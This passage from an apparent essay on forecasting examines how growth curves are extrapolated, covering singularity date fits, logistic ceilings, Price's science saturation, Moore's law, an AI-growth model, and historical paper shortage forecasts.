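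The line is nearly straight because the gap between two past events can't be longer than the time since the earlier one, so no point can lie above the chart's diagonal. A point falls far below it only if two events are very close together relative to their age, which is rare on a short list with a few entries from each era. Seen from 2026, the gaps range from 23% to 70% of the elapsed time. This threefold difference takes up only about a twentieth of an axis that covers ten powers of ten. Events spaced a thousand years apart would form a horizontal line, but a compiler who picks a few events from the last century, a few from the last millennium and a few from the last million years will get a line close to the diagonal.

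Kurzweil replied to Drum by email that a log–log plot shouldn't be extended, and that a valid chart needs a linear time axis. He is right, but this means the straight line on his own chart can't be used to forecast anything. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he told Kelly that "singularity" refers to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is hard to see, and not to a point of infinity. This clarifies what he expects but gives no new reason to expect it in 2045. Korotayev's method answers Kelly better, because it estimates the date from the gaps between milestones instead of assuming that the date is the present.

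### The error in the fitted date

The estimated date of convergence is very uncertain. When Bellina and colleagues refitted the Kurzweil–Modis and Panov lists, they got 2058 ± 18 years for the first, compared with a published date of 2029, and 2016 ± 3 years for the second, compared with 2027.

Part of the first discrepancy appears to come from a mistake. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2022) gives dates in years before 2000. Bellina and colleagues use almost the same numbers as years before 2020, which puts the Internet milestone in 2015 instead of 1995. Correcting this moves their date from 2058 to 2038, but the range is still 36 years wide.

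The correction doesn't affect their larger point that the result depends heavily on where the list ends. Their fit to Panov's list uses the 40-year gap between his 1950 milestone, the information revolution, and the last event, in 1990. It multiplies that gap by about 1.64 and adds the result to 1950, which puts the singularity in 2016. If the last event had been in 1995, the date would have moved to about 2024.

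Bellina and colleagues also argue that the singularity is an artefact of treating separate events as continuous growth. When they calculate one milestone at a time, the sequence can continue past the singular date. However, each gap is still about two-thirds as long as the one before, so the milestones still converge, but on a date 45 years later.

### Modis's test

Modis compared two possible futures. He assumed that all his milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the complexity an event adds multiplied by the time until the next one. A shorter gap then means a larger jump in complexity. His 28 milestones gave 27 jumps, to which he fitted an exponential curve and the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve. He plotted both against the milestone's number rather than its date. Exponential growth by number is singular in calendar time, because each gap is about 47%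 of the one before. His 2022 paper gives the next dates that each curve predicts after 1995:

| Milestone | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

The past data did not rule out either curve. In 2002 Modis reported a confidence level of 70% for the logistic fit and 30% for the exponential. The two curves differ mainly at the last point, the 45-year gap between 1950 and 1995, for which the exponential predicts about 29 years. Those dates come largely from his own list, and he set the error margins for such recent milestones arbitrarily.

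All five exponential dates have passed, and Modis wrote in the 2022 paper that none of the five milestones had appeared. No reasonable choice of events can make the exponential fit, because after 2020 it requires events as important as the Internet every few months, then every few days, and infinitely many by about 2021. This is true even if a supporter disagrees with Modis and nominates the smartphone for 2009 and gene editing for 2015.

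Korotayev's hyperbola is easier to defend for now. If the last milestone was in 1995, the curve puts the next three in about 2012, 2020 and 2024. Gene editing, the first mRNA vaccines and AI would fit those dates well, but only because someone who knows the dates can pick events to match them.

The logistic curve put its first predicted milestone in 2033, but in 2025 Modis counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as that milestone. By his count, it came 28 years after the previous one, compared with 38 predicted by the logistic curve and 14 by the exponential, so the logistic was slightly closer. He then refitted the logistic curve using only the 14 milestones since the domestication of fire, which moved the predicted date of the milestone after AI from 2078 to between 2050 and 2052.

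Modis concludes that complexity may now be at its peak, and calls his method a heuristic indicator, not a precise measurement. Under his definition, nobody can calculate how much complexity AI has added until the next milestone arrives. Unless that milestone comes early, his claim about the peak can't be tested until about 2050.

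## Growth that levels off, and why its ceiling is hard to see in advance

The main objection to premise 3 is that nothing grows forever, so the law behind a forecast may stop holding before the predicted date. Critics who raise it often make their own forecasts of when growth will slow and where it will stop. Those forecasts also extend a curve beyond its data, and many have failed.

### The size of the shortfall

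The logistic equation adds one factor to the equation for exponential growth:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/C)

Here A is the size of the quantity, k is its early growth rate and C is the ceiling. While A is a tiny fraction of C, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As A grows, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At half the ceiling, the midpoint of the curve, the rate is half of k and A grows by the largest amount per year.

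If n is the number of early doubling times left before the midpoint, the solution is A = C / (1 + 2ⁿ), and the early exponential is C / 2ⁿ. Dividing A by the exponential gives 1 − A/C, so the logistic curve lies below the exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. For example, it is 10% below when it reaches 10% of the ceiling, but only 1% below at 1%. The table shows this for a ceiling of 1,000.

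| Early doubling times before midpoint | Logistic curve | Early exponential | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 30 | 31 | 3% |
| 3 | 111 | 125 | 11% |
| 2 | 200 | 250 | 20% |
| 1 | 333 | 500 | 33% |
| 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 3 after | 889 | 8,000 | 89% |

Historical counts can easily be off by 10%, and with errors that large, the bend in the curve can't be distinguished from noise until about three doubling times before the midpoint.

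In practice the slowdown stays hidden longer, because nobody knows the early exponential. A forecaster fits an exponential to all the data so far, including the slowing part, and gets a slightly lower growth rate, which hides much of the bend. Suppose she has nine exact measurements, one per doubling time, ending two doubling times before the midpoint. The last one is 20% below the early exponential, but the best-fitting exponential is within 8% of every measurement. One doubling time later, the shortfall is 33%, and the best fit is still within about 15% of every measurement. A large number of independent measurements would reveal the bend sooner, but measurements in historical series often share errors, as when a database gradually adds older journals.

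### Fitting a ceiling to early data

A forecaster who expects growth to slow can fit a logistic curve instead. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) why this seldom works. Early measurements determine the growth rate k well but contain almost no information about the ceiling C, because the term containing C still has little effect on the curve. Measurements from after the midpoint determine the ceiling but not the early growth rate. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) gives a worked example in which estimating the ceiling from early and middle measurements alone produced an extremely wide range.

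Early estimates of the ceiling also tend to be too low. Sandberg and colleagues found that early fits tend to put the midpoint close to the date of the forecast, and therefore the ceiling at about twice the current level. When they fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated midpoint moved later with each new forecast until the actual midpoint arrived. They also cite a July 2020 forecast that COVID-19 infections worldwide would eventually total 14.12 million. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times that many cases. Forecasts that world oil production was about to peak have also failed repeatedly. In the twentieth century, Raymond Pearl and others predicted a series of ceilings for the world's population, which passed each of them without pause, according to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*.

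Knowing the growth rate in advance should make the ceiling easier to estimate, and Sandberg and his co-authors tested this. They took five noisy measurements from the first half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. But their method assumed, before using the measurements, that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The average of that range is 1, the correct answer, so ignoring the measurements would have given a better average than either. The test is therefore weak evidence of how much knowing the growth rate would help someone with no idea of the ceiling.

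They discuss another rule of thumb, that a logistic forecast becomes reliable once growth has passed a third of the ceiling. Forecasters can apply it only if they already know the ceiling from another source, such as the size of the population a disease can infect.

Growth may not slow along a logistic curve at all. Sandberg and his co-authors describe a process that stays exactly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling. No number of perfect measurements before that point would reveal where the ceiling is. Growth can also slow without having a ceiling, as Elitzur (2022), in *A General Description of Growth Trends*, shows with a family of such curves. The simplest replaces the logistic factor with a division:

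dA/dt = kA / (1 + A/C)

When A is 10% of C, this quantity's percentage growth rate is 91% of its original value, compared with 90% for the logistic curve. But it passes C and keeps growing, eventually by a constant amount each year. So even a forecaster who measures a slowdown correctly may not know whether growth will stop.

### Price's forecast of saturation

Derek de Solla Price, whose counts of journals and scientists came up earlier, was among the first to apply the S-curve to science. Merton and Garfield write that his 1963 book emphasised the logistic character of science's growth more than its exponential growth. Price argued that science had grown by five orders of magnitude but could not grow by another two. If it did, there would be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population", as quoted in Today in Science History's *Derek J. de Solla Price Quotes*,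 and research would cost twice as much money as there was. He concluded that "scientific doomsday" was less than a century away.

At his doubling times of 10 to 15 years, a hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, or 66 to 100 years, which puts the limit between about 2029 and 2063 if we count from 1963. According to a June 1963 review in The New York Review of Books, trained scientific workers made up about 2% of the American labour force, and research took about 2% of national product. A hundredfold increase would indeed bring research spending to twice the national product. The number of scientists would reach two per worker, not two per inhabitant, but that is equally impossible.

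This part of the argument is sound, but it shows only the latest date by which growth at the old rate must end. Price also suggested that the end might already have begun. In a passage quoted in The Scientist's *Science's Go-Go Growth*, he wondered whether science had outgrown its adolescence and its growth was "about to stop".

Price was more definite two years later. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965), he wrote that scientific manpower and literature in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had fallen increasingly short of the old trend since about 1950. He calculated that the transition from free to saturated growth takes about three doubling times, whatever the ceiling, and so expected a "virtual breakdown" 30 to 45 years after 1950. His estimate of the duration is reasonable, because a logistic curve rises from about a quarter of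 its ceiling to three-quarters in three doubling times. The start of the transition is harder to date. Price had to infer it from the shortfall, which he said the recovery from the Second World War had at first concealed.

*Is More Science Really Less Science?* (Baker, Powell and colleagues, 2025) calls his prediction "strikingly false", because mainstream journals in science, technology and medicine now publish more than 3.5 million papers a year. That is a fair criticism of his suggestion that growth was about to stop. But his arithmetic implied a deadline that has not yet passed, and in the 1965 paper he expected developing countries to keep world science doubling at its usual rate while the leading countries slowed.

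### American physics and world publications

In *The Big Crunch*, the physicist David Goodstein (1994) argued that the slowdown had already happened. He plotted the number of physics doctorates awarded each year in the United States, which rose from about 10 in 1900 to 100 in 1930 and 1,000 in 1970, then stayed around 1,000 until 1994, when his data end. He wrote that the old curve would have reached about 10,000 by then. His rounded figures imply tenfold growth every 35 years, which gives about 4,900, but even that is about five times the actual number.

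His other example is less reliable. Price's curve, which extrapolates to a million journals by 2000, counts every journal ever founded, including those that have closed. Goodstein compared that million with the 40,000 journals that existed. At the rough rates in Price's 1965 paper, with new journals adding 17% a year and closures removing 10%, about 40% of all journals ever founded would still exist. The fair comparison is therefore between 400,000 and 40,000, a tenfold gap rather than a twenty-five-fold one.

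Growth in physics doctorates also leveled off with little warning. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate would have halved by the time the number of doctorates reached half its ceiling. Goodstein instead describes a golden age from 1950 to 1970, when new doctoral graduates could choose among excellent jobs, and says growth then "stopped cold".

The number of papers published worldwide, meanwhile, kept growing. Both findings can be true because Goodstein counted people in one field in one country, while Baker and his co-authors counted papers in all the sciences worldwide. Suppose the established countries publish a steady 80 papers a year, while newcomers start at 20 and double their output every ten years. The world total rises by 20% in the first decade, 50% in the third and 80% in the fifth, even though the established countries' output has stopped growing.

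Something similar has happened since 1950, though less starkly. According to Baker and colleagues, the number of countries and territories publishing scientific papers rose from 36 in 1950 to 220 in 2020, and the number of universities and colleges doing so rose from 260 to about 41,000. Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim, in an article excerpted by Digital Scholarship, also point to the spread of science to new places and the rise of China.

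The number of papers can also grow without more scientists, so a limit on the number of scientists does not set a limit on the number of papers. *The strain on scientific publishing* (2023) reports that two large databases indexed about 47% more articles in 2022 than in 2016, or 6.6% more each year, while the number of practising scientists grew little, if at all.

Some of these sources of growth are running out. Almost every country now publishes research, and about 40% of the world's young people already enter higher education, so that share can grow to at most two and a half times its current level. Output per scientist has no such obvious ceiling unless someone imposes one, as arXiv did with its monthly cap.

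### Successive S-curves and Moore's law

Growth can also continue past a real ceiling if a new technology takes over as the old one levels off. Price called this "escalation". The New York Review of Books describes it as a new curve starting from the ceiling of the previous one, and gives the founding of universities at the end of the Middle Ages as an example.

Suppose each new technology has ten times the ceiling of the last and reaches its midpoint ten years later. If each grows faster than the overall trend while it is young, the sum of their S-curves grows tenfold every ten years for as long as new technologies keep arriving. On a logarithmic scale, the sum is close to a straight line with small ripples. One technology levelling off is therefore no evidence that the trend is ending, but the straight line does not show that the newest technology has a successor.

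Moore's law is the best-known example. In 1965 Gordon Moore noted that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he expected this to continue for at least ten years. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. In a 2021 study of transistor density on Intel's chips, David Burg and Jesse Ausubel found six waves of growth. In each, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely grew for at least three. Someone looking only at one of the pauses could easily have concluded that Moore's law had ended.

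Engineers have predicted the end of Moore's law for decades, usually because of a real limit in the technology of the time. In the 1980s many thought chipmakers could not use light to print features much smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre, but manufacturers did so by switching to shorter wavelengths. In 2007 Intel changed the material of the insulating layer inside each transistor, which had become so thin that current leaked through it. A few years later it replaced flat transistors with upright ones, which leak less. In 2005 Moore expected a fundamental limit within ten to twenty years, and in 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, declared the law dead.

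Some of these predictions had a basis. Processor clock speeds, which had risen along with transistor counts, levelled off in the mid-2000s. Doubling has also slowed, despite the growing research effort that Bloom and his co-authors measured. The sceptics were often right about a particular technology but wrong to assume that nothing would replace it. Still, a long series of successors does not guarantee another, as the airspeed record showed.

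The size of the next wave of growth is also hard to predict. A century ago, Pearl and Lowell Reed proposed that populations might grow through successive logistic steps. According to *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth*, their approach described the American population up to 1930, but growth in the following decades was significantly greater than it predicted.

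### A multi-logistic model of AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, used successive S-curves to forecast the development of AI. They fitted a sum of three logistic curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems between 1950 and 2023:

N(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Here t is the year and a₀ is the starting level. Each wave i has a ceiling aᵢ, a midpoint mᵢ and a timescale wᵢ, and early on it doubles every 0.69 × wᵢ years.

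| Wave | Ceiling (systems) | Midpoint | Early doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1957 | 1.6 years |
| Second | 63 | 1993 | 5.1 years |
| Third | 1,665 | 2024 | 3.0 years |

In the model, AI develops fastest around 2024 and levels off between 2035 and 2040, unless there is a fundamental innovation. The total number of systems would roughly double from 2023 to 2040. A single logistic curve fitted to AI papers on arXiv gave similar dates, and a logistic fit to the number of transistors in graphics chips approached saturation after 2035. Jin and colleagues conclude that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

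The estimates show what looks very much like the bias that Sandberg and his co-authors describe. The third wave's estimated midpoint is a year after the last data point, and its estimated ceiling is 2.4 times the level the wave had reached at that last point. The estimated midpoint for arXiv papers is also within two years of the end of its data. The same bias could explain why the two datasets agree.

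The data also barely distinguish growth that levels off from growth that accelerates. On a standard measure of fit that penalises extra parameters (lower is better), the multi-logistic model scored 168.6 for the total number of systems. A log-periodic power law, a formula that accelerates towards a critical date, scored 168.9. The multi-logistic model had a much smaller average percentage error, 3% against 15%, but both formulas explained more than 99.9% of the variation. A single exponential fitted far worse, which Jin and his co-authors take as strong evidence against continued exponential growth. But a single exponential also fits badly when growth speeds up, and the third wave grew faster than the second.

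Their forecast holds only if there is no fourth wave. Someone in 1995 who knew the first two waves perfectly but did not foresee the third would have expected the total to stop at about 79 systems. By 2023 the fitted curve had reached about 770. Jin and his co-authors expect new breakthroughs before the third wave runs out, so their model at most predicts when deep learning's growth will end, not when progress in AI will end.

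There has been little time to test the forecast. A logistic curve is nearly straight around its midpoint, so the model predicts only about 5% fewer new systems in 2026 than in 2024, whereas an exponential predicts an increase. Counts of papers are a poor test, because AI agents have changed how much work a paper represents. Progress on broad measures of what AI systems can do has not slowed since 2024, which is evidence against the claim that development was fastest then. It does not refute the curve, which tracks the number of systems rather than their abilities. Relying on a count is also a problem for the conclusion about a singularity, since a few very capable systems could matter more than hundreds of ordinary ones. Critics who extrapolate rely on premise 2 as much as the forecasters they criticise.

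### What a limit says about timing

If the ceiling is known independently of the curve, it does set a latest date. A quantity of size A that doubles every T years reaches a ceiling C after

T × log₂(C/A) years,

so growth at that rate has to end by then. The date is not very sensitive to the ceiling when growth is fast. Raising the ceiling tenfold adds 3.3 doubling times, which is 50 years if the quantity doubles every 15 years but less than 7 if it doubles every two. Even a rough estimate of the limit can therefore be useful for a fast-growing quantity.

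The formula gives no earliest date for growth to stop. American physics stopped expanding at about 1,000 doctorates a year in a country of some 200 million people, far below any limit set by population. A critic who expects growth to stop within twenty years has to identify something that will stop it by then, such as a shortage of money, trained people or a particular material, and show that nobody will find a way around it. A forecaster who expects growth to continue has to explain why none of these will stop it first.

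## The predicted shortages of paper

Several forecasters thought that a shortage of paper would limit the growth of printed information, whereas Fremont Rider worried about where libraries would put their books. They reasoned that more information needs more paper, which is made from rags or trees, and that the supply of those is limited. The same reasoning appears in forecasts that AI developers will run out of text to train on. The forecasters below started from the price of rags, or from the growth of population, income and literacy, rather than from the doubling of information itself.

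Forecasts of demand, supply and shortages are easy to confuse. A demand forecast estimates how much people would buy if incomes and prices developed as assumed, while a supply forecast estimates how much mills could make. A shortage forecast compares the two at a particular price. Suppose publishers would buy 110 tonnes of newsprint, the cheap paper used for newspapers, at $200 a tonne, but mills can make only 100. At that price there is a shortage of 10 tonnes. If the price rises to $300 and publishers then want only 100 tonnes, there is no longer a shortage, although some newspapers may have closed.

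### Rags, esparto and wood

In the early nineteenth century, papermakers in Europe and America worked mainly with cotton and linen rags. The supply of rags depended on how much cloth people wore out, which had little to do with how much printers wanted to print. According to Magee's *Rags, esparto, and wood* (1997), the supply could no longer keep up with the paper trade by the middle of the century, and raw materials made up more than half of a mill's running costs.

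Richard Herring, in *Paper & paper making* (1855), reported that prices had risen by at least 20% and that a £1,000 prize was on offer for a good substitute for rags. He thought the alarm exaggerated and called the scarcity "comparatively trifling". People had already tried making paper from nettles, thistles, hop stems and cabbage stalks, and a book from 1772 contained more than sixty specimens that one experimenter had made from different materials. Herring objected to the cost of such substitutes. Rags were cheap because they had few other uses, and years of washing had already done part of the papermaker's work. Raw plants needed expensive chemical treatment, and tropical fibres also had to be shipped across an ocean.

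Herring also described a new machine that made pulp by pressing blocks of wood against a wet grindstone. He expected the pulp to be used only for coarse paper, and thought it unlikely that anything would reduce the value of rags for making writing and printing paper.

Even the extent of Britain's dependence on foreign rags was unclear. Herring wrote that the country used well over 120,000 tons of rags a year and imported three-quarters of them. In 1861 a House of Commons committee estimated that papermakers used about 15,000 tons of foreign rags, a fifth of all the rags used for white paper. The committee saw little success so far in the search for new fibres.

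Esparto, a wild grass from Spain and North Africa, was the substitute that rescued British mills. Thomas Routledge, in *Bamboo, Considered as a Paper-Making Material* (1875), says he was the only manufacturer using it up to 1860, when Britain imported less than 1,000 tons. The American Civil War then threatened the supply of cotton, and other papermakers adopted his process. Imports passed 50,000 tons in 1865 and reached 140,000 in 1871. It also helped that caustic soda, which mills used to break down raw plants, became much more widely available. The government helped too by abolishing the duty on paper in 1861, which removed excise officers from the mills. The Spectator (1907) considered their removal an incalculable benefit because it left makers free to change how they worked.

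But by 1875 esparto was running short too. Its price had nearly doubled since the early years, and collectors in Spain were pulling up the plants by the roots. Routledge estimated that the plants would take at least fifteen years to grow back from seed. To replace esparto, he recommended two materials from the tropics, bamboo, for which he had developed his own process, and sugar cane waste. He dismissed ground wood as a filler, like the clay that papermakers used to bulk out cheap paper. Chemically treated wood made better pulp, but it was costly, and several British mills had given it up.

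Wood was already replacing rags elsewhere. According to the Skyscraper Museum in New York, nearly all of the city's newspapers were using newsprint containing some wood pulp by the 1870s, and newsprint made entirely from wood by the 1880s. *Wood Pulp and Newspapers, 1867–1900* (Smith, 1964) connects wood pulp with the fall in American newspaper prices and the rise in circulation. By 1886 nearly every significant newspaper in the country cost one or two cents. Competition between publishers also lowered prices, so wood pulp may not explain the whole fall.

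Rags and esparto did run short, so the complaints of scarcity in 1854 and 1875 were right at the time. But Herring and Routledge, who both knew papermaking well, failed to recognise that wood would become the substitute, even though Herring had described it and Routledge's competitors were using it. Their failure shows that a material may have a replacement even when experts cannot yet name a good one. The replacement was also slow, with about thirty years between the rag alarm and newspapers made entirely from wood.

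### Forecasts of demand after 1949

After the Second World War, paper rationing continued in much of Europe. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, considered newsprint necessary for literacy and a free press. Its study *The Problem of Newsprint and Other Printing Paper* (1949) estimated that the world would want at least 10 million tons of newsprint by 1955, while production stood at 8 million and capacity at 9 million. The study predicted that local shortages would persist but that the world shortage of raw materials might be less serious than people had feared.

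The alarm peaked soon afterwards. In 1951 the UN's Economic and Social Council described the lack of paper as a crisis that threatened education and culture in several countries. A year later the Council found that the short-term situation had improved enough to make immediate international action unnecessary (Roberts, 2025, *The paper famine*).

The best-documented forecast came from a meeting of 27 experts and advisers that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) held in Rome in September 1959. FAO's *Pulp and paper prospects* reports that world consumption of paper and paperboard had grown from 28 million tons in 1938 to over 62 million in 1958. The experts expected it to reach 88 million tons in 1965, including 17 million of newsprint, and 134 million in 1975, including 26 million of newsprint.

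FAO's staff based these figures on estimates of how paper consumption responds to national income, rather than extending a curve. They made the estimates by comparing countries and by following each country over time, and found a weaker response in richer countries. They then assumed future rates of income and population growth. According to FAO's *Pulp and paper demand, supply and trade*, the experts called the results "working tools" rather than predictions. They had reviewed the previous decade's forecasts and found that nearly all of the earliest had been too low, especially the informed guesses.

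The meeting estimated that producing the additional pulp needed by 1975 would take about 280 million cubic metres of wood a year, a third of what the world was then cutting for industry. It expected difficulties in parts of Asia and Eastern Europe and warned that a lack of paper could hold back poor countries. But it did not predict that the world would run out. In 1958 the mills had about 4.5 million tons more capacity than normal growth in demand required, and their expansion plans covered most of the increase expected by 1965.

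The clearest comparison between prediction and outcome is for newsprint. Leo Lintu, a forestry officer at FAO, gives world demand from 1970 onwards, and Roberts gives production for 1961 and 1972. The figures marked "about" for 1955 and 1965 are interpolated, assuming steady growth between known years.

| Forecast | Quantity | Forecast (million tonnes) | Outcome (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
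| UNESCO, 1949 | Newsprint, 1955 | At least 10 | About 10.7 |
| FAO, 1959 | Newsprint, 1965 | 17 | About 16.8 |
| FAO, 1959 | Newsprint, 1975 | 26 | 20.7 |

The forecasts for six years ahead were good. The one for sixteen years ahead was a quarter too high, and demand did not reach 26 million tonnes until about 1981. The year 1975 was an unlucky choice because it followed a jump in prices. Publishers had also begun to waste less paper and print on thinner sheets. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the average weight of newsprint fell from 52 to 48 grams per square metre, so a tonne covered about 8% more area.

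The growth rate for paper of all kinds was close to what the Rome meeting expected. The meeting's figures imply growth of 4.6% a year from 1958 to 1975. Lintu puts newsprint at 15% of all paper in 1988, which makes the total about 217 million tonnes and average growth since 1958 about 4.3% a year.

A later forecast from Canada, which has a large paper industry, was less accurate. In 1975 the Canadian government predicted that world paper consumption would rise from 160 million tonnes that year to 335 million in 1990. On that path the world would have used about 304 million tonnes in 1988, 40% more than it did. Anyone who compared the Canadian figures with the available forests would therefore have overestimated the coming strain.

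### The paper famine of 1973–74

Newspaper owners who met in Manila in 1967 warned of a severe newsprint shortage by 1970. The shortage came three years late, after experts had stopped worrying about it. Roberts quotes *The Book Hunger*, a study of publishing in poor countries from the early 1970s, which found "no real paper problem" in the world as a whole and predicted that production would stay ahead of demand. Within months the price of newsprint was rising steeply. After going up by $41 a ton over the decade to 1973, it rose by $130 in the next two years, nearly doubling.

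The shortage came mainly from problems in production, not from a lack of trees. Heavy spring rain delayed logging in Canada, then railway workers went on strike, and a dispute at the leading mills cut the country's output from 25,000 to 19,000 tons a day. That loss was about a tenth of world production, which was roughly 60,000 tons a day. Rising oil prices then made paper more expensive to produce. The industry also had little spare capacity, because a surplus in the 1960s had kept prices low and discouraged companies from building mills. Concern about forests played a smaller part, as when Sweden postponed decisions on new mills in 1973 until it had finished a study of its timber.

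Publishers responded by buying more than they needed, in case prices rose further. Experts later agreed that this stockpiling was the main cause of the crisis, and FAO blamed a "false scarcity attitude". That may be true of the world total, but newspapers that could not buy paper still faced a shortage, even if other publishers had plenty.

FAO estimated that newsprint consumption fell by 5% in rich countries and by 20% in poor ones. Large Western newspapers had long-term contracts, and some owned shares in mills, so they could manage by dropping a few pages or a supplement. Most newspapers in Africa and Asia paid the current market price, using foreign currency that their governments also needed for food and oil. The Nordic countries, which supplied over 80% of Africa's newsprint, cut the continent's allocation from 60,000 tons in 1973 to 19,600 in 1974. Tanzania's only privately owned newspaper,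 *Ngurumo*, went from six pages to four, and Ghana's *Pioneer* closed. In Uganda, market traders bought up copies of a newspaper because they had no other wrapping paper.

Early in 1974 FAO's director-general, Addeke Boerma, forecast an extremely serious shortage of all paper products for years to come. He reasoned that the capacity planned for the next five years would not be enough and that the deficit would grow at an accelerating rate. His forecast assumed that producers would keep to their existing plans and that demand would keep growing, but both could change once prices had doubled. The worst was over by 1975. By 1980 the world was using 22% more newsprint than in 1975, and in 1982 there was such a glut that a Filipino industrialist said cheap imports threatened his country's paper industry with immediate collapse.

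### The paperless society

In the late 1970s the library scientist F. W. Lancaster predicted a paperless society by the end of the century, rather than a shortage of paper. *Aftermath of a Prediction* (Young, 2008) calls this forecast audacious. Lancaster was right that people would move much of their reading and writing to computers. But for years offices used more paper, because a computer with a printer made it easy to produce another copy. World newsprint use also grew, reaching 32.5 million tonnes in 1988, over 50% more than in 1970.

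The decline came after his deadline, but it was rapid. World newsprint capacity fell from 23.8 million tonnes in 2017 to 13.6 million in 2022, according to Roberts. The 2022 figure is less than the world produced in 1961. In Finland, paperboard production overtook paper production in 2022, and Finnish Forest Industries' *Forest Industry Production Volumes Since 1960* attributes the long fall in paper production mainly to weaker demand for printing and writing grades.

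Paper as a whole has not declined in the same way, because people also use it for boxes, wrapping and tissues. World production of paper and paperboard fell to 401 million tonnes in 2023, which *Global Forest Products Facts and Figures 2023* attributes to digital products replacing printed media. That can be only part of the reason, because production recovered to 423 million tonnes a year later. This equalled the 2021 record, according to the United Nations' *Global Forest Products Facts and Figures 2024*, but graphic papers, used for printing and writing, grew by just 1%. In Europe graphic paper grew by 3.8%, though PITA's *Resilient in uncertain times* describes this as a possibly temporary interruption of a historical decline.

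Meanwhile, the amount of information kept growing. Most of the growth in storage capacity that Hilbert and López measured had nothing to do with paper, so a limit on paper would have been a poor guide to when information would stop growing. A forecaster who knew exactly how fast information would grow after 2017, but assumed a fixed amount of paper per page of text, would still have been badly wrong about newsprint.

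### What makes an input replaceable

Papermakers could give up rags because they needed cellulose fibre, which most plants contain, rather than cotton or linen in particular. Readers could later give up newsprint because they wanted the news, which they could get in other ways. An input is much harder to replace if the user needs its particular properties. Even in papermaking, the properties of the material mattered. Herring noted that paper made from badly treated straw was brittle, and Lintu describes modern presses that need newsprint of high and constant quality.

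A used material can also replace a new one. Participants in the Rome meeting assumed that North America and Western Europe would go on recovering about a quarter of their paper until 1975. In 2024 the world used 243 million tonnes of recovered paper, equal to 57% of the weight of the paper it produced, according to FAO's *Global forest products trade and production show signs of recovery in 2024*. Mills still used close to the 1959 allowance of about 1.06 tons of fibre per ton of paper, so at the old recovery rate of 26% they would have needed roughly 340 million tonnes of new pulp. Actual wood pulp production was 189 million tonnes, according to Global Issues' *Paper and wood* (2025). Forecasters who multiply future paper consumption by today's use of wood per tonne miss savings of this kind.

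The substitute must also be cheap enough when people need it. After 1973, interest grew in making newsprint from bagasse, the fibre left over from sugar cane, which many poor countries had plenty of. But sugar mills burned bagasse as fuel, so the same rise in oil prices that increased the need for a substitute also made bagasse more expensive. Kenya's government turned down one bagasse project partly because it did not want to divert the fuel.

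Scale was another obstacle. Even with improved methods, the smallest practical newsprint mill produced about 50,000 tonnes a year, while eighteen countries in Latin America and the Caribbean each used less than 10,000. A mill that opened at Mufindi in Tanzania in 1985 sold its paper at almost twice the price of imported newsprint, which already carried a 20% duty, and the high prices drove small independent publications out of business. Even so, developing countries as a group raised their newsprint production from about 40% of their consumption in 1980 to more than 60% in 1988, but most of that came from a dozen countries in Asia and Latin America.

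Whether substitution comes in time depends on how long buyers can wait. A newspaper that uses 100 tonnes of paper a month and has 200 tonnes in store will run out in three months if its deliveries fall to a third of their usual level. Plantation trees in the tropics take 10 to 15 years to grow, so planting them in 1973 could have prevented a shortage in the late 1980s but would not have saved the *Pioneer*. An emergency stock works much faster. India proposed one in 1974, called a "world paper bank", but the UN agencies abandoned the idea because it was expensive and publishers needed too many different kinds of paper.

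Buyers can also run short of a material whose use is declining. During the coronavirus pandemic, mills switched from newsprint to packaging, so they had less capacity to make newsprint when newspapers wanted more again. Energy prices rose, and a long strike stopped production at mills owned by the Finnish company UPM. In India, the price of imported newsprint rose from $450 a ton in 2019 to $950 in 2022.

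## How the error of an extrapolated exponential grows

FAO's 1959 forecasts of newsprint use were close for 1965 but a quarter too high for 1975. Forecasts usually get less accurate the further ahead they extend, and premise 4, that the data determine the date precisely enough to call it near, depends on how quickly accuracy falls. A forecaster can be right that growth will stay exponential and still get the date badly wrong, because nobody knows the growth rate exactly.

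### Small errors in the rate

A quantity that grows continuously at a rate g multiplies by e^(gτ) in τ years. Over 100 years it multiplies by 55 at 4% a year, by 148 at 5% and by 403 at 6%. An error of one percentage point in the growth rate therefore makes the result about 2.7 times too large or too small. Over 20 years, the same error changes the result by only about 20%.

Errors in the date grow more slowly. If a forecaster expects a transformation when the quantity reaches 148 times its present level, the wait is 100 years at 5% growth, 125 years at 4% and 83 years at 6%. The error is proportional to the wait, so if the wait is only 16 years at 5%, it is 20 years at 4% and 13 years at 6%. All three dates are just close enough to count as near-term.

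### Why a close fit is not enough

A growth rate can be uncertain even when a straight line closely fits the data on a logarithmic scale. Forecasters often defend a rate by reporting the R² of such a fit, which is the share of the variation that the line accounts for. The usual formula for the error in the slope is valid only if each year's deviation from the line is independent of the last. In records of growth, a year above the line tends to follow another year above it, so twenty years of data contain much less evidence than twenty independent measurements, and the formula understates the error.

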